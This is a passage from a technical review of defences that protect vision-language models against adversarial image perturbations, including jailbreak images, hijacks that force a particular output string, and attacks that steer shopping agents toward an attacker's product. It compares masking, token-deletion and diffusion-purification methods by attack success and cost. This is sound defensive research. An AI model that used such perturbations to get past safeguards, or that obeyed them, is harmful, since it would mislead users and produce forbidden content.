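The rival explanation is that attackers tune perturbations so finely that almost any change ruins them. Chen and colleagues' cyclic shifts support a narrower version, that perturbations are fragile to changes within patches but fairly robust to moving whole patches. The 3-pixel shift also brought the model's internal vectors closer to those for the clean image than the shift of one full patch did. SIGN does change the contents of patches, though usually by only a pixel or so.

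The attacks used to test SIGN may also be easier to stop, because they include no untargeted attacks, which succeed if the model gives any wrong answer. In the prior experiments, 30% of the attacks failed even against the undefended model, so some of the others may have succeeded only narrowly.

### AMIA compares chosen patches with random ones

AMIA changes much more of the image than SIGN, and its designers tested whether it matters which parts are changed. The defence (Zhang, Miao and colleagues, 2025) divides the image into 16 large patches, uses a separate encoder to compare each patch with the user's question, and blacks out the three least similar to it. It also adds an instruction telling the model to state the essential intention of the request, with attention to safety, ethics and law, before answering.

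On three VLMs and four collections of jailbreaks, AMIA raised the average defence success rate from 52.4% to 81.7%. Two of the collections rely on words or pictures that anyone can see, rather than hidden perturbations. On the two that use perturbations, the average rose from about 52% to 91%. AMIA lowered scores on clean benchmarks by about 2 points on average, and by 3.3 points on science diagrams for both LLaVA models. It increased running time by about 14%.

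An ablation on LLaVA-1.5-13B separates the effect of the blacked-out patches from that of the instruction. The middle column gives the defence success rate on one collection of perturbed images, and the last column gives accuracy on MMVP, a set of 300 questions about clean images.

| Defence | Jailbreaks stopped | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.4% | 64.3% |
| Three random patches | 58.6% | 59.3% |
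| Three least relevant patches | 60.1% | 62.7% |
| Instruction | 78.5% | 63.7% |
| Instruction and random patches | 88.9% | 58.7% |
| Instruction and least relevant patches | 89.5% | 63.0% |

Choosing patches by relevance rather than at random adds at most 1.5 points of protection, but it is useful because it keeps 3.4 to 4.3 points more accuracy on clean images. In Lin and colleagues' experiment with DC, removing the attention mask likewise hardly weakened the purifier. In both cases, knowing which parts of the picture matter did little to help the defence find the attack.

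AMIA's instruction protects more than its masking does, but only against jailbreaks. It tells the model to consider whether a request is harmful, which doesn't help when the request is harmless, such as asking which animal is in a picture. Against attacks that cause a wrong label or endless output, AMIA would have to rely mostly on masking patches.

The same ablation is some evidence against the idea that perturbations are fragile to any change. Random masking removed almost a fifth of the perturbation, yet the jailbreak still worked 41% of the time, compared with 60% without a defence. These perturbations may be unusually robust because their designers optimised each image to work with many requests. The test combines only four levels of perturbation with 200 requests, so its 800 cases are far from independent, and the small differences between masks could easily be due to chance.

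The contrast with SIGN may be partly due to how a defence distributes its changes. Three large black squares leave the other thirteen patches, and all the perturbation in them, untouched. SmoothVLM, which did so well against CrossMPI, removes about as much of the image but as scattered pixels. The comparison is only suggestive, because SmoothVLM also votes over several copies and the kind of attack was different.

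Another weakness of AMIA is that it keeps the parts of the image most relevant to the question, which is where Lin and colleagues found that attacks work best. If an attacker alters only the text in the image that a user asks about, AMIA could remove only clean background.

### GTM deletes the tokens with the most influence

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Localize and Neutralize*, looked for the parts of an attacked image that the attack needs. They took an image that makes Qwen2-VL write a particular string and replaced its visual tokens with zeros, a short run of neighbouring tokens at a time. The attack kept working at most positions, but its success rate dropped sharply in a few narrow ranges. They found a similar pattern with a jailbreak image and with an attack confined to a 100-by-100-pixel square.

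So these attacks can survive the loss of most small groups of tokens but depend heavily on a few. Their defence, Gradient Token Masking (GTM), tries to find those few in an image it has never seen:

1. Run the model until it is about to write the first token of its answer, and take the vector $h_1$ from the last layer.
2. Compute how strongly each visual token $e_j$ influences the length of $h_1$.
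3. Replace the 5% of visual tokens with the highest influence with zeros.
4. Let the model answer from the remaining tokens.

The influence score is

$$s_j = \Big\| \nabla_{e_j} \|h_1\|_2 \Big\|_2,$$

and it takes one forward and one backward pass. In LLaVA-1.5, 5% is about 29 of the 576 tokens. GTM acts on tokens inside the model, so unlike SIGN it isn't an input-side defence.

The probability of the first answer token would be a more obvious thing to differentiate, but it fails when an attacked answer begins with the same word as an honest one. Let $\tau$ be that word, $p_\tau$ its probability and $z_\tau$ the raw score from which the model computes the probability. Then

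$$\nabla \log p_\tau = \nabla z_\tau - \sum_{\tau'} p_{\tau'} \nabla z_{\tau'}.$$

If the model is almost certain of $\tau$, the sum nearly equals $\nabla z_\tau$, so the gradient almost vanishes. The gradient then carries little information about the rest of the answer, where the attack takes effect.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, $s_j$ ranks the tokens in nearly the same order as the attack's full loss would. One assumption is that the gradient driving the rest of the answer points in the same direction as $h_1$, which is hard to justify in general. In practice the score helps only a little. When the attacked and honest answers began with the same token, 24.55% of attacks (27 of 110) got past GTM, compared with 30.91% (34 of 110) for a version based on the output scores, and this gap could be chance. When the first tokens differed, both versions let through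 0.91%.

Against most attacks, GTM was far more effective than that ablation suggests. The table shows how often attacks succeeded.

| Attack | No defence | GTM |
|---|---|---|
| VMA, five goals, Qwen2-VL | 90.54% | 0.00% |
| VMA, five goals, Phi-3-Vision | 99.09% | 1.64% |
| VMA, five goals, LLaVA-1.5 | 99.64% | 1.27% |
| ImgHijack, particular string, 16/255 | 100.00% | 2.73% |
| ImgHijack, particular string, 64/255 | 100.00% | 5.45% |
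| ImgHijack, particular string, moving 320-pixel square | 48.18% | 13.64% |
| UMK, image and text altered together | 98.18% | 24.55% |

VMA computes a perturbation for one question, while ImgHijack's images work with many questions. GTM did worst when the attacker also altered the text, because deleting visual tokens leaves the altered text intact. As with SIGN, the attacks were not adapted to the defence.

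GTM also removes the most influential 5% of tokens from clean images, but Zhang and colleagues report virtually no loss on MM-Vet, a benchmark of varied questions that includes reading and arithmetic. In one example, the defended model still added the prices of two wines correctly. This is surprising because losing only a few tokens could stop LLaVA from naming an object in Neo and colleagues' experiment. Perhaps the tokens that most affect the length of $h_1$ on a clean image aren't the ones that describe its objects. Removing more than 5% of the tokens lowered the MM-Vet score and stopped few additional attacks. GTM increased the average time per answer from 3.28 to 3.50 seconds.

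GTM's results are the best evidence that some places in an attacked image matter much more than others. They give only limited support to SIGN's prior, because GTM locates these places separately for each image and question, whereas the prior is a fixed map. A fixed map could mark them only if attacks tended to depend on the same positions from image to image. Overlaying SIGN's prior on GTM's scores for the same attacked images would test this. If the positions vary, SIGN may still work because its replacements are spread over the whole image and so reach the critical tokens anyway.

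### Tensor decomposition changes every feature a little

A defence can also simplify all the vectors inside the encoder instead of deleting some of them. In *Robust Vision-Language Models via Tensor Decomposition*, Patel, Allie and colleagues (2025) assume that a perturbation adds fine, irregular detail to these vectors, while the meaning of the picture lies in a few broad patterns. They therefore rebuild the vectors from a limited set of patterns and discard the rest.

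Their most effective version is the tensor train. It approximates each entry of a three-dimensional block of numbers $T$ by a product of small matrices:

$$T[i,j,k] \approx G_1[i]\,G_2[j]\,G_3[k]$$

The first factor is a row of $r$ numbers, the second an $r$ by $r$ matrix and the third a column of $r$ numbers. The rank $r$ limits how much detail the approximation $\hat{T}$ can keep. The encoder then continues with the mixture $\alpha T + (1-\alpha)\hat{T}$, so a small $\alpha$ means it uses mostly the approximation.

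Patel and colleagues tested this on CLIP without a language model, using PGD at 8/255. The defence raised Recall@1, the share of image-caption searches that return the correct match first, from 7.5% to 19.8% on Flickr30K and from 3.8% to 11.9% on COCO.

The effect of the rank fits their explanation. On a single layer, ranks from 8 to 32 gave the best results, about 10.7% on Flickr30K. At the highest ranks tested, the figure fell to 7.6%, about the same as with no defence, because the approximation kept the perturbation along with everything else.

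The method is less lightweight than its designers suggest. The reported 22% extra running time is for one layer, but the best results require five layers, which makes the encoder take 3.93 times as long. The third dimension of $T$ is probably the batch of images that the encoder processes together, since one image yields only a two-dimensional table of positions and features. If so, the repaired vectors for one image depend on which other images are in the batch, which may be a problem in practice.

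These low recall scores are not comparable with the success rates of SIGN and GTM, which had to prevent only particular outputs. Here, the attack pushed the image's vector away from its caption in any direction, and a search fails whenever another match ranks higher. The scores therefore don't show that simplifying all the features works worse than deleting a few tokens.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

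SIGN's ablations lack a test with randomly chosen pixels. The idea isn't exotic, since pixel deflection, an older defence for classifiers, already replaced random pixels with their neighbours. A useful experiment would keep SIGN's replacement rule and its 564 pixels but vary how it selects them:

- SIGN's normal selection
- SIGN's selection after shuffling the prior's scores among the patches
- one random pixel in almost every patch
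- random pixels packed into a dozen patches

If the prior identifies sensitive places, the normal selection should clearly beat the other three. If disturbing most patches is enough, one random pixel per patch should do about as well as SIGN, and the packed pixels should do much worse. If almost any change disrupts the perturbations, all four should give similar protection.

The comparison should also control for the size of the changes. A random pixel usually resembles its neighbours, so replacing it changes little, whereas SIGN selects pixels that stand out. Another version should therefore change random pixels by the same amounts as SIGN changes its selected pixels. Otherwise, any advantage of SIGN could be due to its larger changes alone.

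The experiment should include untargeted attacks and count correct answers, so that a defence gets no credit for replacing one wrong answer with another. It should also repeat the attacks with many more optimisation steps. If SIGN's protection then fell sharply, much of its reported success would have been against attacks that only just worked.

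## What does diffusion purification add, and what does it cost?

A diffusion purifier redraws the whole image, whereas SIGN leaves 99.5% of the pixels unchanged. The purifier covers the image and its perturbation with random noise, then uses a generative network to remove the noise and fill in the detail it hid. If the attacker doesn't know about the defence, this can stop perturbations that survive compression and rounding. But the network often redraws small text wrongly, and purification takes seconds per image, compared with about a hundredth of a second for JPEG.

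### How DiffPure works

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure as a defence for image classifiers. Developers train a diffusion model by adding noise to clean pictures in many small steps, until only noise is left, and teaching a network to undo each step. To generate a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and works back through all the steps. DiffPure joins this process partway:

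1. Add Gaussian noise (random values that follow a bell curve) to the received image, up to a chosen level $t$ between 0 (no noise) and 1 (practically pure noise).
2. Let a pretrained diffusion model remove the noise step by step, from level $t$ back to 0.
3. Give the resulting image to the classifier or VLM.

Wu, Ye and Gu (2022), in *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification from Random Noise*, write the perturbation as a separate term in the formula for the first step:

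$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,d + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $x$ is the clean image, $d$ the perturbation and $\epsilon$ the noise. The number $\alpha_t$ falls from 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ rises. The same factor multiplies $x$ and $d$, so the image and the perturbation fade at the same rate. Purification works only because the perturbation is usually much fainter than the image content that matters.

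With a common noise schedule, and colours scaled to run from −1 to 1, the noise at $t = 0.075$ has a standard deviation of about 33 levels on the 0 to 255 scale, relative to the picture. This is enough to hide a perturbation of 8 levels. A dark table against a pale wall remains easy to see, because the two differ by 100 levels or more over thousands of pixels. But the noise also hides a thin grey pen stroke, and the diffusion model has to fill in something plausible. That is good enough for grass or fur, but it may turn one digit into another.

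The guesses tend towards clean pictures because the network was trained only on clean pictures, as *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification* (2022) explains. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) argues that more noise also makes an attacked image statistically harder to tell from a clean one, so the two should look alike after denoising. It adds that too much noise destroys the meaning of the picture. *LightPure* (2024) reports that DiffPure needs noise for only 7.5% to 15% of the full number of steps, depending on the dataset. By the same calculation as before, that is a standard deviation of 33 to 66 levels.

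### DiffCAP adds noise until the image's vector settles

A fixed noise level may be too high for a faint perturbation and too low for a strong one. Fu and colleagues' DiffCAP chooses the level for each image. It raises $t$ by 0.01, adds the noise, and computes CLIP's vector for the noisy image. It repeats these steps until the cosine similarity between consecutive vectors is at least 0.96, then uses the diffusion model to clean the image.

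The threshold of 0.96 comes from 100 pairs of clean and attacked images. Fu and colleagues added noise to both until the similarity scores of the two groups became statistically indistinguishable, then took the average score of the clean group. This calibration requires examples of attacks, but the threshold varied little across five versions of CLIP, staying between 0.956 and 0.967.

Fu and colleagues also prove a recovery theorem for CLIP used as a classifier. It assumes that multiplying all pixel values by the same number doesn't change the label. It also assumes that, at every noise level, CLIP gives a noisy copy of the clean image the right label with probability at least $p_1$ and any other label with probability at most $p_2$, where $p_1$ is larger. Under these assumptions, enough noise makes the right label the most probable one for the attacked image too. Enough means a standard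 deviation of

$$\sigma > \frac{2\,\|d\|_2}{\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)},$$

where $\|d\|_2$ is the Euclidean length of the perturbation and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve.

The theorem's guarantee is weak in practice. If every colour value in a 224 by 224 image moves by 4/255, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the perturbation has a length of about 6.1. Even with $p_1$ = 99% and $p_2$ = 1%, the noise would need a standard deviation of 2.6 to cover this perturbation. That is about 20 times the noise that DiffPure adds at $t = 0.075$, and DiffCAP usually adds less than DiffPure. The second assumption also fails near $t = 1$, where almost nothing of the picture is left for CLIP to recognise.

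A second theorem supports the stopping rule. If the encoder responds smoothly to its input, an upper bound on the change in its vector from one noise level to the next shrinks as the noise grows. But this holds for clean and attacked images alike, so a stable vector doesn't show that the attack has gone. DiffCAP relies on its calibrated threshold to decide when enough noise has been added to remove the attack.

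### Captions survive purification better than text

Fu and colleagues tested DiffCAP with attacks computed on the undefended model. The table gives LLaVA-1.5-7B's scores on clean images before the slash and on images attacked at 4/255 after it. The first two columns are CIDEr scores for captions and the last two are percent accuracy on questions, with 500 images per dataset. JPEG-DL is a version of JPEG compression with trained settings.

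| Defence | COCO | Flickr30k | TextVQA | VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115.5 / 3.1 | 77.5 / 1.0 | 37.1 / 0.0 | 74.5 / 0.0 |
| JPEG-DL | 113.3 / 77.2 | 74.8 / 47.9 | 34.6 / 21.1 | 68.8 / 45.8 |
| CLIPure | 115.1 / 3.4 | 76.9 / 1.5 | 36.1 / 1.4 | 73.3 / 2.1 |
| DiffPure | 106.5 / 105.0 | 65.5 / 63.2 | 20.9 / 22.2 | 67.3 / 66.0 |
| DiffCAP | 120.4 / 116.9 | 75.0 / 72.1 | 28.3 / 28.9 | 70.3 / 68.5 |

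With DiffPure and DiffCAP, the model scores nearly the same on attacked images as on clean ones, so the attack has almost no effect. The remaining loss comes from redrawing the picture and is largest on TextVQA, where DiffPure lowers LLaVA's clean score by 44%. DiffCAP lowers it by 8.8 points, and JPEG-DL by only 2.5 points.

Whether DiffCAP is worth using depends on the share of images that are attacked. If attackers used this perturbation on fewer than about 23% of the images, LLaVA would answer more TextVQA questions correctly with no defence than with DiffCAP. On the general questions of VQAv2, the threshold is about 6%.

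CLIPure shows that a good defence for a classifier can be useless for a VLM. It raised CLIP's accuracy on attacked pictures of objects from 0% to 80.1% but left LLaVA's captions worthless. Fu and colleagues think this is because CLIPure repairs only the class token, which LLaVA doesn't use.

The gap between purification and compression widened at a larger budget of 16/255. On COCO, LLaVA scored 109.7 with DiffCAP, 100.0 with DiffPure and 5.0 with JPEG-DL. In a jailbreak test at the same budget, MiniGPT-4 gave forbidden answers to 24 of 40 harmful prompts with the attacked image, 14 after DiffCAP purified it, and 16 with a clean image. DiffCAP therefore removed the attack's effect, but it couldn't improve the model's own refusals.

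It is less clear whether DiffCAP beats DiffPure because it chooses a noise level for each image. In these tests DiffPure used a fixed level of 0.075, and DiffCAP usually stopped far below that. When Fu and colleagues lowered DiffPure's level to 0.02, DiffCAP's lead on COCO captions at 4/255 shrank from 11.9 points to 5.9. Against an 8/255 attack that took the defence into account, the same change widened the lead from 11.7 points to 18.2. Neither fixed level suits every attack, but the comparison didn't include a level between 0.02 and 0.075, which might have come closer to DiffCAP.

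DiffCAP takes about 1.1 seconds per image and DiffPure about 2.3. Adding noise and computing the vector take about 10 milliseconds per round, so nearly all the time goes into denoising. *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024) notes that the computation a diffusion model needs grows in proportion to the number of denoising steps. DiffCAP is faster because it starts from less noise and so needs fewer steps to remove it.

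### DiffPure-VLM first teaches the model to tolerate noise

DiffPure leaves some noise in the image. In *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025) found that this noise can itself be harmful, because many VLMs were never trained on noisy images. Random noise with a standard deviation of a tenth of the brightness range lowered InternVL2-8B's score on the MM-Vet benchmark from 59.9 to 54.4. It also made models more likely to continue provocative prompts with toxic text. For MiniGPT-4, the share of toxic responses rose from 34.8% with a clean image to 44.1% with a noisy one.

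Wang and colleagues then purified attacked images with DiffPure at 50 of 1,000 steps. Purification reduced MiniGPT-4's share of toxic responses from 53.6% to 45.0% at a budget of 16/255, from 59.4% to 45.5% at 32/255, and from 67.2% to 44.5% at 64/255. The purified results are close to the 44.1% for images with only random noise, and purifying those noisy images did not change their share. DiffPure apparently turned the effective perturbation into ordinary noise but did not remove the harm that ordinary noise causes.

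They also compared the distribution of the leftover pixel changes with a bell curve and found a fairly close match. This is weaker evidence than the toxicity rates, because the distribution alone can't show whether a perturbation is dangerous. Shuffling a perturbation's pixels would destroy the attack but leave the distribution unchanged.

DiffPure-VLM therefore combines the purifier with a model tuned to tolerate the noise the purifier leaves behind. Wang and colleagues trained only the vision encoder, using 4,467 general instructions and 2,000 about safety, and added random noise to 70% of the images. Training took about three hours on one A100 processor. The table gives the share of toxic responses under attacks at 32/255.

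| Model | Clean image, original model | Clean image, tuned model | Attacked image, tuned model | Attacked and purified image, tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 50.5% | 29.9% | 70.6% | 33.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 57.7% | 43.6% | 62.5% | 43.9% |
| MiniGPT-4-13B | 34.8% | 16.0% | 53.7% | 13.6% |

Tuning alone doesn't stop the attack, but adding purification brings toxicity back to roughly the level for clean images. Much of the improvement over the original models must come from the safety instructions, because toxicity also fell on clean images, where there was no noise to tolerate.

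Noise still raised InternVL2's toxicity by 12.2 points, from 27.7% to 39.9%, after tuning on VLGuard, an older safety dataset used without added noise. After Wang and colleagues' tuning, which included noisy images, noise raised toxicity by 4.6 points. The two datasets differ in other ways, so not all of that gap is due to the noisy training images.

The tuning lowers InternVL2's score on clean MM-Vet images by 3.7 points and LLaVA's by 2.7, before any purification. It also requires access to the model's weights, which DiffPure alone doesn't.

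### CoDefend trains the purifier on attacks and adds a prompt

*CODEFEND* (Zhu, Hua and colleagues, 2025) trains the purifier and leaves the VLM unchanged. It starts from InstructPix2Pix, a diffusion model that edits an image according to a written instruction, and trains it on pairs of attacked and clean images with an instruction to remove the adversarial noise. DiffPure's network, by contrast, was trained only on clean images.

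The second part of CoDefend is a text prefix placed before the user's question. To find good prefixes, Zhu and colleagues searched for words that helped BLIP and BLIP-2, two older VLMs, answer questions about purified images correctly. They then trained a language model, LLaMA-2-7B, to write prefixes for new questions. Their training template contains only the question, and LLaMA-2 doesn't take images as input, so the prefix can't depend on the image.

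When the test used the same kinds of attack as the training, the trained purifier accounted for most of the gain in accuracy. On BLIP-2 with images from the BARD attack, question-answering accuracy was 31.25% without a defence, 46.88% with DiffPure, 62.50% with the trained purifier, and 65.63% with the trained purifier and the prefix together. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 32 images, which would mean that the prefix added one correct answer. On the same basis, it would have added seven correct answers out of about 190 images across all seven combinations of model and attack.

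The prefix did worse on unfamiliar attacks. In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained only on BARD and tested the defence on three other attacks against BLIP.

| Attack on BLIP | No defence | DiffPure | Trained purifier | Purifier and prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLAttack | 50.42% | 44.54% | 58.82% | 50.42% |
| BSA | 61.83% | 50.38% | 64.12% | 56.49% |
| Transfer | 53.54% | 74.80% | 88.98% | 82.68% |

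Adding the prefix lowered accuracy by 6 to 8 points in all three cases, and on VLAttack it cancelled all the benefit of purification. On BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4, the prefix helped slightly in three of the four tests and made no difference in the other. Since the prefix may either help or hurt, it is a poor addition to a purifier that works without it.

The trained purifier also damages clean images less than DiffPure does. LLaVA-1.5's captions for these images scored 95.13 with no defence, 90.96 with the trained purifier and 79.48 with DiffPure on CLIP's measure of how well a caption fits its picture. But captioning is an easier test than reading small print, which the purifier may damage because InstructPix2Pix works on a compressed version of the image and has to recreate fine detail from it. A test on clean TextVQA images would measure that damage.

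### A stronger attack separates purifiers from cheap defences

Most of these tests used perturbations that people can hardly see, but Lin and colleagues attacked their shop pages at a visible budget of 64/255. For each page they computed eight perturbations on the undefended Qwen3-VL-8B. Five were smooth patterns, and three were optimised to survive random compression, rescaling, noise and blur. They scored each defence on a page by its result against the most damaging of the eight. Without a defence, at least one perturbation made the agent pick the attacker's product on 43 of 60 pages.

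The table gives the agent's accuracy. The lightweight defences in the first three rows are tuned to reduce accuracy on clean pages by no more than DC does. DC is a purifier designed for classifiers, as is SSNI, which estimates a noise level from the image. For the last column, Lin and colleagues first processed the attacked photographs as a website typically would, shrinking them to half size, compressing them as JPEGs and enlarging them again.

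| Defence | Clean cost, points | Worst attack | After website processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0% | 68.3% |
| Rounding to 3 bits | 3.0 | 36.7% | 66.7% |
| Random noise of 8/255 | 2.5 | 30.0% | 65.8% |
| DiffCAP | 1.0 | 30.0% | 60.0% |
| SSNI | 2.5 | 56.7% | 88.3% |
| DC, 4 steps | 3.0 | 87.5% | 90.8% |
| DC, 200 steps | 3.0 | 88.3% | 90.0% |

Under attack, four-step DC keeps more than twice the accuracy of the best lightweight defence with the same loss of accuracy on clean pages. The difference is far too large to be chance, even with 60 pages, and it appeared again on 273 new pages, where DC kept 83.2% and the best lightweight defence 44.0%. Harsher compression doesn't close the gap. JPEG at quality 10 reached 68.3% against the worst attack, but it lost 7.5 points on clean pages.

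On a real website the advantage would probably be smaller. After website processing, the smooth perturbations succeeded on only 2 of 60 pages, and DC's lead over JPEG fell from 47.5 points to 22.5. A purifier adds even less against a faint perturbation that hasn't been made to survive processing. Lin and colleagues ran PRAC, the attention attack on shopping agents, on these pages at 8/255, and the agent kept at least 95% accuracy with JPEG or blurring.

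### One fixed noise level is enough

DC and SSNI both use the image to set where noise is added, or how much. DC uses a mask to add noise up to $t = 0.4$ in the 15% of the page that draws the most attention from the model's encoder, and up to 0.2 elsewhere. Removing the mask made no measurable difference to accuracy under attack and changed clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point. Applying the higher noise level to the whole page lowered clean accuracy by 8.5 points and gave no extra protection.

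SSNI's estimated levels defended less well than a fixed level. Lin and colleagues compared SSNI with a purifier that always uses $t = 0.175$ and has the same clean accuracy, 90.5%. Under the worst attack, accuracy was 75.0% with the fixed level and 56.7% with SSNI. On new pages, the gap was 17.9 points.

SSNI fails here because its estimator doesn't distinguish a smooth, strong perturbation from the content of the photograph. Its estimated level for the product photographs was 0.0785 when they were clean and rose by only 0.0008 when they carried a smooth perturbation. The estimates still have some value, since a purifier fixed at 0.048, SSNI's average level over the attacked pages, kept only 33.3%. Although SSNI adds far too little noise, it evidently puts more of it where it is useful, perhaps because its estimator gives a busy photograph a higher level than a blank background.

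The results for fixed noise levels show how much noise is enough. The second column below is calculated from the noise formula, assuming Lin and colleagues' diffusion model uses the same schedule as DiffCAP's.

| Fixed level $t$ | Noise, in colour levels | Clean cost, points | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 12 | 0.4 | 27.1% |
| 0.1 | 43 | 1.0 | 51.7% |
| 0.2 | 92 | 4.0 | 85.0% |
| 0.3 | 157 | 7.0 | 88.3% |
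| 0.4 | 259 | 15.5 | 81.7% |

Accuracy rises most steeply between levels 0.1 and 0.2, where the noise becomes larger than the perturbation's 64 colour levels. Above 0.3, the purifier destroys more of the product than of the attack. DiffCAP does poorly because it can stop at too low a level. Its minimum for strong attacks is 0.04, which adds noise of about 18 colour levels, and its stopping rule can be met soon after that. A fixed level of 0.2 needs no mask or estimator and comes within 2.5 points of DC. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, against the perturbations hardened for websites, DC with its mask, DC without it and the fixed level all scored 78.3%.

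However, the success of purification doesn't depend only on the strength of the perturbation. Wang and colleagues' purifier added noise of only about 22 colour levels, yet it reduced the effect of jailbreak perturbations of up to 64 levels to that of ordinary noise. Those perturbations were made with plain PGD and weren't trained to survive compression or blur.

Purification can defeat a perturbation without removing it. Lin and colleagues found that a median of 91% of the smooth perturbations' energy (the sum of the squared pixel changes) remained in the product photographs after four-step DC. Random noise differs from pixel to pixel and averages out over an area, so a broad tint remains visible through it, and the diffusion model reproduces the tint along with the product. The agent still usually chose correctly. DC may therefore work partly by disturbing details that the attack depends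 on, much as small shifts of the image do.

An estimated noise level may still be useful when perturbations are faint. On TextVQA at 8/255, the agent kept 84.7% accuracy with SSNI and 87.6% with DC, a difference within error, and SSNI lost slightly less accuracy on clean images. Lin and colleagues' finding that estimates add nothing applies to strong perturbations on shop pages, made by an attacker who doesn't know about the purifier.

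### Seconds per copy, and many copies

DC's official version uses 200 denoising steps and takes 45.57 seconds to purify one shop page on an H100 processor. The four-step version takes 1.05 seconds and protects equally well. On a TextVQA photograph, the times are 63.70 and 1.41 seconds. Cutting the steps by a factor of 50 makes the purifier about 45 times faster.

Four steps are probably enough because DC starts from a partly visible picture. Wu and colleagues tried a purifier that instead starts from pure noise and uses the attacked image only as a guide. On thumbnails from ten categories, its accuracy was 91.4% with 50 steps but 9.2% with 25, which is no better than guessing.

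These times are for a single purified copy, or draw, and DC needs several because its output is random. On shop pages, Lin and colleagues average the model's scores for the five products over four draws. Purification then takes 4.2 seconds per page, compared with three minutes for the 200-step version.

Reading text takes more computation. On TextVQA, DC uses 20 draws per question, which take 28 seconds of purification and 20 runs of the VLM, and its score on clean images drops by 4.0 points. With a single draw the score drops by 10.8 points, so the other 19 draws recover 6.8 points and add about 27 seconds.

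| Purifier on a shop page | Seconds per draw | Draws | Total seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC, 4 steps | 1.05 | 4 | 4.2 |
| DC, 200 steps | 45.57 | 4 | 182 |
| SSNI | 12.35 | 10 | 124 |
| DiffCAP | 0.57 | 8 | 4.6 |

Purification time also depends on image size, because the purifier processes the image in tiles. With Lin and colleagues' layout, a shop page of 960 by 540 pixels needs 15 overlapping tiles, and a full-screen image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels would need 45. If the time grows in proportion to the number of tiles, four draws of a full screen would take about 13 seconds. For an agent that looks at 20 such screens to complete a purchase, purification would take more than four minutes.

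## Can repeated answers or a prior check spare clean images?

A purifier redraws every image, so clean images, which are probably most of what a service receives, lose detail too. Some defences instead have the model answer several times, using different views of the image or different wordings of the question, and compare the answers. Others check for signs of an attack and run a computationally intensive recovery step only if they find some. Both approaches aim to protect the model without degrading clean images, but they take extra computing time.

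### Voting over masked copies

*Safeguarding Vision-Language Models Against Patched Visual Prompt Injectors* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents SmoothVLM, a defence against stickers, which are small rectangles where the attacker can set every pixel but can't change the rest of the image. SmoothVLM makes $N$ copies of the image, blacks out 5% to 20% of the pixels in each, chosen at random, and has the VLM answer from every copy. A language model sorts the answers into those that carry the attacker's message and those that don't, and SmoothVLM returns a random answer from the larger group.

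If a single masked copy escapes the attack with probability $\alpha$, the vote succeeds with probability

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^t(1-\alpha)^{N-t}.$$

With ten copies, and ties counted as successes, the vote succeeds 99.99% of the time for $\alpha = 0.9$, 83% for 0.6 and 37% for 0.4. Voting raises the success rate when most copies are safe and lowers it when most are not.

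Sun and colleagues also give a lower bound for $\alpha$. Suppose the attack fails with probability $1-\epsilon$ once at least a share $q$ of the sticker's pixels is black. Then

$$\alpha \ge (1-\epsilon-\mu)\cdot P(\text{at least a share } q \text{ of the sticker is black}),$$

where $\mu$ allows for the effect of masking the rest of the picture. Take a sticker of 50 by 50 pixels and $q$ = 15%. Masking 15% of the image reaches that share of the sticker only about half the time, but masking 20% almost always does. The bound is no guarantee against new attacks, because $\epsilon$ has to come from tests on known ones and $\mu$ is an assumption. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, have since worked on making formal guarantees feasible for VLMs.

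Using ten copies reduced the attack success rate to below 5% on 300 stickers that had fooled the undefended model. The answers recovered the content of the clean image in 67.3% to 95.0% of cases, so some answers were wrong even though they didn't contain the attacker's message.

SmoothVLM doesn't really spare clean images, because the answer it returns always comes from a copy with missing pixels. In *VALD*, Kadvil, Fares and Tal (2026) scored how closely captions matched human ones in meaning, with 1 as a perfect match. With SmoothVLM, the score on clean images fell from 0.722 to 0.713 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 0.723 to 0.702 for Qwen3-VL-4B. The defence took 52.7 seconds per image, against 1.8 seconds for an undefended caption.

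Kadvil and colleagues also tested SmoothVLM on perturbations that cover the whole image. Against one called MF-ii, at a budget of 16/255, it raised LLaVA's score from 0.268 to 0.679. Sun and colleagues concede that SmoothVLM remains vulnerable to whole-image perturbations, but this one was computed without taking the defence into account.

### Partial views correct the full view

Defense through Partial-Perception Supervision (DPS), from Zhou, Wang and colleagues' *Defending LVLMs Against Vision Attacks Through Partial-Perception Supervision* (2024), takes three crops of each image: one from the centre, one from a random place, and one around the main objects, which a VLM picks out. The model describes each crop and answers the question from it. It then receives the full image, the question and the three partial answers, and gives its final answer based on the full image. Each image therefore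 requires four answers, plus the work of choosing the third crop. DPS has no threshold and treats every image the same way.

The idea comes from how the model responded to hints in Zhou and colleagues' examples. A false hint in the question changed its answer about an attacked image but not about a clean one. Warning the model that it might be under attack didn't help, but a correct hint did. The partial answers are meant to supply that correct hint.

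DPS reduced attack success by an average of 76.3% across six collections and three commercial models. The tests used only images that had fooled the undefended model, so the success rate without a defence was 100%. For attacks that aim for a false answer, DPS lowered the rate to 31% on Qwen-VL-Plus and 39% on both GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-1.5-Flash. For jailbreaks, it lowered the rates to 27%, 5% and 8%, but the last prompt in those tests also told the model to avoid harmful topics. On clean MM-Vet images, scores stayed level or fell slightly.

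Different kinds of crop can work better together than several of one kind. On one collection of misleading images, the attack success rate was 46% with either one or three random crops, and 24% with the three different crops. But on another collection, the crop around the main objects alone reduced the rate to 31%, almost as low as the 30% with all three together.

### Why DPS did badly in later tests

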